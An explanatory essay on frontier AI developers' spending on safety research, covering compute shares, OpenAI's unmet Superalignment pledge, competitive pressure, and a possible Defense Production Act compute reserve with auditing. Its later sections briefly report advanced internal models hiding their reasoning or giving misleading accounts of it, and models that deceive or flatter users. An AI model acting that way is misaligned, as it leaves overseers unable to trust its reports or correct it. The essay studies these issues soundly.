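The most basic objection to these models is that they treat the trade-off between care and speed as a single choice, while real developers make several. A company might spend heavily on protecting its models from theft, moderately on testing them before release, and hardly anything on interpretability. Each of these takes a different amount of time and protects against a different danger. Extra testing before a release delays the product, but the company can train its next model in the meantime.

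Some safety work also makes money, because customers pay for AI models that follow instructions and don't invent facts. A developer will do that work even in a close race. Pressure to hurry probably does the most harm to work that brings in no sales, such as studying whether a model might deceive its developers in future. A formal model that represents care as a single number could show no change in the total even if the most important part disappeared.

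Developers also use compute to serve customers, who receive 45 per cent of it in Gan's model. Serving them adds nothing to what the model's laboratories try to maximise, so laboratories that were free to choose would move all that compute into safety. Gan therefore has to fix the safety share in advance. A real company needs the revenue from customers, so its choice would differ from that of a government project without any.

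Finally, the original model assumes that full care guarantees safety and that no care guarantees disaster. If nobody yet knows how to align a very capable system, a developer could put all its effort into care and still fail. More chips would help only if safety researchers had experiments ready to run on them. Otherwise, a developer that received twice the compute would spend most of the increase on capability, however long its lead.

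## What developers spend on safety research, and whether an order could protect it

In the race models, care is a quantity that somebody can set, or at least observe. For real developers, the nearest equivalent is the safety share, the fraction of their compute, staff or money that goes to alignment, interpretability and related research. Outsiders know very little about this share. Anthropic is the only leading developer publicly known to have measured its own share of compute, and its figure covers one week.

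### What outsiders can count

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6 per cent of its research and development compute from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Research and development compute excludes the compute used to serve customers. If Anthropic split its compute evenly between customers and research, as OpenAI roughly did in 2025, safety work got about 3 per cent of the total. Based on Epoch AI's estimate of Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025, 3 per cent would be about 36,000 H100-equivalents, several times the capacity of Isambard-AI, the British public supercomputer.

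A one-week sample can misrepresent the safety share of compute, because the share depends on how much other research is running that week. If safety work used a steady 6 units of compute, while other research used 60 in a quiet week and 140 during a large training run, the safety share would fall from 9 per cent to 4 per cent.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports Anthropic's caution that safety research's share of compute does not show the company's total effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training. This is reasonable, since a researcher can spend months studying a model without training a new one. But any developer with a low share could give the same explanation, and outsiders would need staff numbers to check it.

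Figures on safety staff are also scarce, and companies define their safety teams differently. The non-profit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers on their safety practices, found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, now called SpaceXAI. Deutscher's *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans to move more than 100 additional engineers to its safety team.

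Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge from their titles which of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers were about safety. The proportion about safety was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at Google DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic. Readers pointed out that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not included, and that developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. The count therefore reflects what companies choose to publish more than how they divide their resources.

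No leading developer is known to publish a separate figure for its spending on safety research. Governments and charities do announce their budgets for it, which are small by the industry's standards.

| Funder | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | About £66 million a year | Testing models, and safety research |
| The Alignment Project, run by the same institute | £15 million in July 2025, £27 million by February 2026 | Grants for alignment research |
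| Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving | $40 million offered in February 2025 | Technical safety research, including interpretability |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million in February 2025 | The science of AI safety |

By comparison, Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI plans to spend about $50 billion on compute in 2026. If half of that went to research, and OpenAI's safety share were the same as Anthropic's 6 per cent, its safety researchers would use $1.5 billion of compute that year. OpenAI has not published its share, so this only illustrates the scale. But it suggests that a change of one percentage point in a single large developer's safety share could matter more than the whole budget of any funder in the table.

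Spending on interpretability is even harder to separate, because the 6 per cent figure combines it with other safety work. The clearest figures are for investment in Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, which raised $50 million in April 2025 and another $150 million in February 2026. Its investors presumably expect to make money from tools that explain and adjust models, so these sums don't measure what anyone would spend on interpretability for safety alone.

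### OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI made the best-known promise of compute for safety research. It set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI systems much more capable than people, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The company disbanded the team in May 2024, when it had about 25 members.

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, interviewed half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said the team never received close to 20 per cent. OpenAI set compute budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra chips between budgets, but managers routinely refused the team's requests. The team published a study in December 2023 on using a weaker model to supervise a stronger one, but a source said the lack of compute held back its more ambitious ideas. A later New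 Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to a summary in daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

OpenAI did not answer Kahn's questions. That summer, it told US senators it had meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, not just one team. Nobody outside the company can check whether it kept that broader promise, because it has not published the total for that work.

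The wording was also too vague to enforce. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether it would get 20 per cent each year, 5 per cent each year, or very little until the fourth year. Even 20 per cent each year would have been a shrinking share of OpenAI's total compute, because the pledge referred only to the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units and the total then tripled every year, a steady 20 units would be 7 per cent of the total after one year and less than 1 per cent after three.

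Competition was probably one reason for the shortage. Jan Leike, who led the team with OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Office politics may have been another reason. Sutskever had voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and stopped working at the company when Altman returned. This left the team without the one person who had enough influence to argue for its budget. Five sources said the team found it harder to get compute after that, while another said the problem had existed from the start.

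In August, Fortune (2024) named eight other safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that about 16 of the roughly 30 people who had worked on AGI safety remained. Some of those who left continued the same work elsewhere, so the field lost fewer safety researchers than OpenAI did.

### Signs that competition weakens safety commitments

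The clearest evidence of competitive pressure is in the companies' own policies, some of which cite competitors as a reason for relaxing a rule. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might adjust its safety requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute found that by mid-2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approached a danger limit, and that some had made their promises depend on what competitors did. These changes show that competition affects what companies will promise, but not how much compute safety researchers lost, if any.

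The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had given some testers only days to examine new models, compared with about six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the process more efficient. Both accounts may be true. A computer can run thousands of standard questions overnight, but people still need time to find problems that nobody thought to test for.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build tools to slow AI development if necessary. It had 1,134 signatures on the first day (SiliconANGLE, *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development*, 2026) and more than 1,200 by the next (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026). OpenAI also endorsed it as a company (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*).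 The request makes most sense if the signatories think no company can safely slow down alone, and *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) describes the laboratories' position similarly. The letter is about the pace of development and gives no figures for safety spending.

Some staff are more worried about their own employers. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. Many employees no longer believed that the strongest internal models could be released safely, and some feared that executives would put profits first. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that might slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. The interviews are good evidence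 that the concern is widespread in both companies, but worried people are more likely to talk to a reporter.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has an interest in how the public sees the company, but he also knows its budget. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real" and also describes a "Race to the Top", in which good safety practices attract employees and customers until other companies copy them. Amodei asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practices led them to choose Anthropic, and says those companies then take more interest in the practices.

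Anthropic backed up the essay by delaying the main training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to develop better safeguards. Deutscher reports that OpenAI announced a similar step within hours. In July the Future of Life Institute had observed that no company would commit to slowing down first, so the delay was a real change, though a small one. In early November 2026, a few weeks before the essay, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported a group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as fast as the year before.

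### Does racing cause the safety share to fall?

None of this evidence directly measures how competition changes the safety share, and one company's figure for one week cannot show a trend. Researchers would need figures from several developers over several years, including periods when competition became stronger or weaker for reasons unrelated to safety.

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it expects its figures, including those on compute, to change if developers coordinate on slowing down. The company is in a good position to know, but it does not say how much the share going to safety would rise.

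The safety share can also fall while safety research grows. If a developer uses 10 of its 100 units of research compute for safety, and a year later uses 18 of 300, the share has dropped from 10 to 6 per cent but its safety researchers have 80 per cent more compute. The extra compute would clearly help with a fixed task, such as finding out why a particular model lies, but it might still be too little if the new models are much harder to understand.

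Developers can also change their safety spending for scientific reasons. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team put less emphasis on a popular method, which trains a second network to sort a model's internal signals, because the method had performed poorly on practical tasks. An outsider who saw only the compute figures might have blamed the change on commercial pressure.

The safety index allows a rough comparison between companies. The three developers with the highest grades, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, were also among the leaders in AI. This fits the race models in which a follower neglects safety to catch up, but leading companies may simply have more money for safety. Money is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because xAI received a failing grade despite having one of the world's largest clusters. Its managers may care less about safety.

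Competition can also increase spending on safety work that customers notice. Thompson (2026), in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety lets it pursue its business interests aggressively. If so, safety and profit do not always conflict, but the overall share spent on safety would not show whether less profitable safety research had grown or shrunk.

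The evidence makes it likely that competition weakens promises and shortens testing. There is weaker evidence that competition reduces the share of compute used for safety, though the Superalignment team's experience is what one would expect if it did.

### Turning compute into alignment research

Extra compute helps only if researchers can use it, and until recently a safety team might not have had enough people to use a large cluster. AI agents are changing this. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Their best methods outperformed ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

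The use of AI agents to do research is the strongest reason to think that directing chips to safety could produce results quickly. It also weakens the argument that safety research needs little compute, because agents need chips both to reason and to run experiments. Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, IT之家 reports. As agents do more of the work, a team's output will depend more on its chips and less on its number of staff.

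The results may not carry over to the hardest problems. The failures were easy to measure, so the agents could try many methods and keep the ones that scored well. Researchers have no such score for a large model that hides its aims. Judging which research is worth doing is also difficult for AI. In another 2026 study, *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked them to choose between the two in each pair. The best model agreed with experts 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for people. Compute can therefore produce many possible solutions, but people still have to decide which questions to ask and whether to trust the answers.

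Agents speed up capability research as well, so the division of chips between the two still matters.

### Could an allocation order include a safety reserve?

The President may attach conditions to an allocation order under the Defense Production Act. One condition could require a project that receives compute to use a fixed share of it for alignment and interpretability research. No President is publicly known to have attached such a condition, and no court has considered one.

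The government's case would be strongest if it gave extra chips to a military project and attached the condition to them. An army has good reason to want a model that does what its operators intend, and defence contracts often require testing. The project would be unlikely to sue because it would be getting something valuable. If the government was paying for the compute, it could write the reserve into the contract and would not need the allocation power.

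An order requiring every developer to devote 20 per cent of its existing compute to safety would be much harder to defend. Developers would receive nothing in return, and the order would regulate how they do research instead of dividing a scarce supply. The objections to a ban on rival training runs would also apply.

The Commerce Department might instead use a set-aside to hold 20,000 chips for defence-funded safety researchers at universities and government institutes, who would then place rated orders for them. This would keep the chips out of the developer's control. But at $2.50 per chip-hour, someone would have to pay about $440 million a year for them, far more than most safety funders have.

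An order could reserve chips for safety research but could not supply the people to use them. Project leaders who objected to the reserve might assign the chips to a few junior researchers and claim to have complied.

Enforcement would depend on the officials who wrote the order. The Act's fines are small, so the officials' strongest threat would be to take the chips back, which would delay the project they were trying to speed up. Outside researchers who noticed a breach would probably have no right to sue. The President could also drop the condition at any time, and would be most likely to do so when a rival seemed to be catching up and race pressure was strongest.

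### Twenty per cent of what?

A reserve for safety research needs a more precise definition than OpenAI's pledge had. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips and uses half for customers and half for research. A 20 per cent reserve would be 20,000 chips, or two fifths of its research compute, if measured against the total, but 10,000 if measured against research compute alone. Under the second definition, the developer could also shrink the reserve by moving chips from research to customers, although that would slow its capability work too.

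The order would have to measure chip use rather than chip ownership. A developer should not get full credit for setting aside 10,000 of its oldest chips and leaving them idle. It also should not get full credit for offering 10,000 chips scattered over many sites, because researchers studying the largest model need chips connected well enough to run it.

The hardest part of protecting safety research is defining it. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) address a closely related problem, how to limit the compute that companies use to make AI more capable. They want a definition that experts can apply consistently and that still slows progress when companies change or redescribe their work to avoid it. The simplest solution is to count everything an AI company does as capability work. They prefer to exempt some narrow safety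 and product work, but would rather count harmless work as capability research by mistake than exempt actual capability research.

A reserve built on the same principle would exclude work that serves both purposes. A project might report using 20,000 chips for safety research, with 6,000 running alignment and interpretability experiments, 8,000 training the next model to follow instructions, and 6,000 checking customers' requests for misuse. All of this could reasonably be called safety, but instruction-following also makes the model more useful, and the company needs the misuse checks to sell its product. Under a strict definition, only the 6,000 chips running alignment and interpretability experiments would count toward the reserve.

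Some of the best safety research also makes models more capable, and researchers might avoid it if a strict definition excluded it. A looser definition could give such work partial credit, but officials would then have to argue over the right fraction for every project.

### Metering, auditing and relabelling

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out how companies could measure compute by purpose. Both are co-authors of *AI 2027*. They designed the system to verify a slowdown, but much of it would suit a reserve. It has four steps:

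1. The company logs every job that runs on its chips, with the chip-hours, the type of chip and the time. For a research job it also records the owner, the code and data, and any AI agents involved.
2. AI systems and people sort the jobs into capability work and everything else. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how many were idle.
3. The company publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. It also describes a random sample of, say, 30 projects that it classed as something other than capability work. Projects that used more compute are more likely to appear in the sample.
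4. An outside auditor checks the result.

Their example, which uses invented figures, shows how much a company's reported safety share depends on what it labels as safety. The company uses 4 per cent of its compute for research that does not improve capabilities and another 4 per cent for classifiers that look for misuse. If it labelled both as safety, it would report 8 per cent instead of 4, with no change in how it used its compute.

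Dean and Larsen do not think the basic system would stop a company determined to evade it. The company could run capability experiments on outside computers, or describe them as something else. Its leaders might not have to lie, because staff under pressure to meet a target can convince themselves that a doubtful project qualifies. They think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6 per cent. If that means six percentage points, a reported reserve of 20 per cent could be 14 per cent, and a reported share of 6 per cent could be zero.

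To check whether chips were used for safety research, an auditor would need to see code, internal messages and how the results were later used. Suppose a safety team uses 5,000 chips to have a model produce difficult problems and careful answers, supposedly to study its reasoning. If another team then trains the next model on those answers, the 5,000 chips have contributed to capability research. The auditor could discover this only by following the data from one team to the other.

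Some of this access already exists. In September 2026, Anthropic said it would give outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). It plans to give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessors and have them check figures such as its compute shares. The company describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). Auditors can verify fairly easily that a chip was running, but it is much harder to verify what it was used for, and a secret military project would admit fewer people able to check.

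### A reserve when the project doubles its compute

Suppose a project has 100,000 chips for research and uses 20,000 of them for safety. An allocation order then gives it another 100,000. If the reserve for safety is a fixed 20 percent, safety research gets 40,000 chips, but capability research doubles too.

Doubling the chips for both model development and safety research may leave safety further behind, because some work takes the same time however many chips are available. For example, the project might initially need 12 months to build its next model and 12 months to learn how to make it safe. Extra chips could speed up seven months of the model work but only four months of the safety research, which depends more on people's thinking. The outcome depends on how the order divides the new chips.

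| Rule | Safety chips | Capability chips | Safety share | Safety research takes | The model takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the order | 20,000 | 80,000 | 20% | 12 months | 12 months |
| Reserve stays at 20,000 chips | 20,000 | 180,000 | 10% | 12 months | 8.1 months |
| Reserve is 20% of all chips | 40,000 | 160,000 | 20% | 10 months | 8.5 months |
| Half of the new chips go to safety | 70,000 | 130,000 | 35% | 9.1 months | 9.3 months |
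| All of the new chips go to safety | 120,000 | 80,000 | 60% | 8.7 months | 12 months |

If safety research's share stays at 20 per cent, the model is ready six weeks before the developers know how to make it safe. The research keeps up only if its share rises to about a third. These numbers depend on the assumed durations, which nobody knows for real projects. If agents could do most of the safety research, extra chips would shorten more of it and a smaller reserve might be enough. If the main obstacle is that nobody has the right idea yet, even the allocation in the last row would not help much.

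The project could undo this benefit by relabelling capability work as safety research. If it filled 20,000 chips of its 40,000-chip reserve that way, the auditor's report would still show 20 per cent, but the project would be back in the second row, with the model ready almost four months too early.

If the new chips came from rival developers that had been using 6 per cent of them for safety, the order would end 6,000 chips' worth of safety research. The country's total for safety would rise from 26,000 to 40,000 chips, a smaller gain than the project's own figures show. Some of the lost research might also have used methods that the favoured project does not try.

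A well-designed order would therefore increase the computing capacity reserved for safety research as the project grew. It would let the project lend unused reserved chips to customers, so that they did not sit idle, but not to capability researchers, so that the project could not speed up by neglecting safety. It could also forbid the next large training run until the safety team had used its share. Delays in safety research would then hold up capability research too, giving the project's managers a reason to protect the safety team's share.

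### Other ways to protect safety research

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2024), Bengio, Hinton and colleagues ask large technology companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on safety and ethical use. Because the target is a share of spending, a company that had enough chips could spend more on researchers instead. The target also covers more than alignment and interpretability, so companies could more easily meet it by relabelling other work. If OpenAI spends $25 billion a year on research compute, a third of that alone is more than $8 billion, which safety researchers would struggle to spend well at first. No leading developer is publicly known to have adopted the target.

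Public compute for outside researchers avoids most of the relabelling problem, because the developer does not decide what they work on. The United States began a pilot of a National AI Research Resource in January 2024, and its first call for proposals favoured research on safe and trustworthy AI. Britain's Alignment Project offers researchers grants and up to £5 million of cloud computing from Amazon, enough to rent about 300 chips for a year at $2.50 per chip-hour. Outside researchers would also need access to the internals of the leading models, since much interpretability research is impossible through an ordinary chat service. Reserved chips inside the developer's cluster would let them do more, but the developer would then have to trust them with its most valuable secrets.

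Amodei's November 2026 proposals for legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside companies, and would limit how fast AI can improve itself, but they do not include a fixed safety share. The government could also block models that reached certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety. Such a rule would depend on results, so a company would gain nothing by relabelling its research. But it would need reliable tests of whether a very capable model is safe, and Mills reports that advanced internal models have sometimes hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it. A compute reserve could help provide the computing capacity to develop those tests, so the two policies would work better together than either alone.

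The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement of 29 September 2026, deals with staff and oversight. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. This could matter most at SpaceX, which owns the developer that the safety index criticised for having no meaningful safety team. But OpenAI's Superalignment team could not get the chips it asked for, despite having able researchers and a public promise. The companies' minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. If they required each safety team to report the compute it had requested and received, the outside auditors could check the figures against the company's logs, and the public would learn far more than it can from one week at Anthropic.
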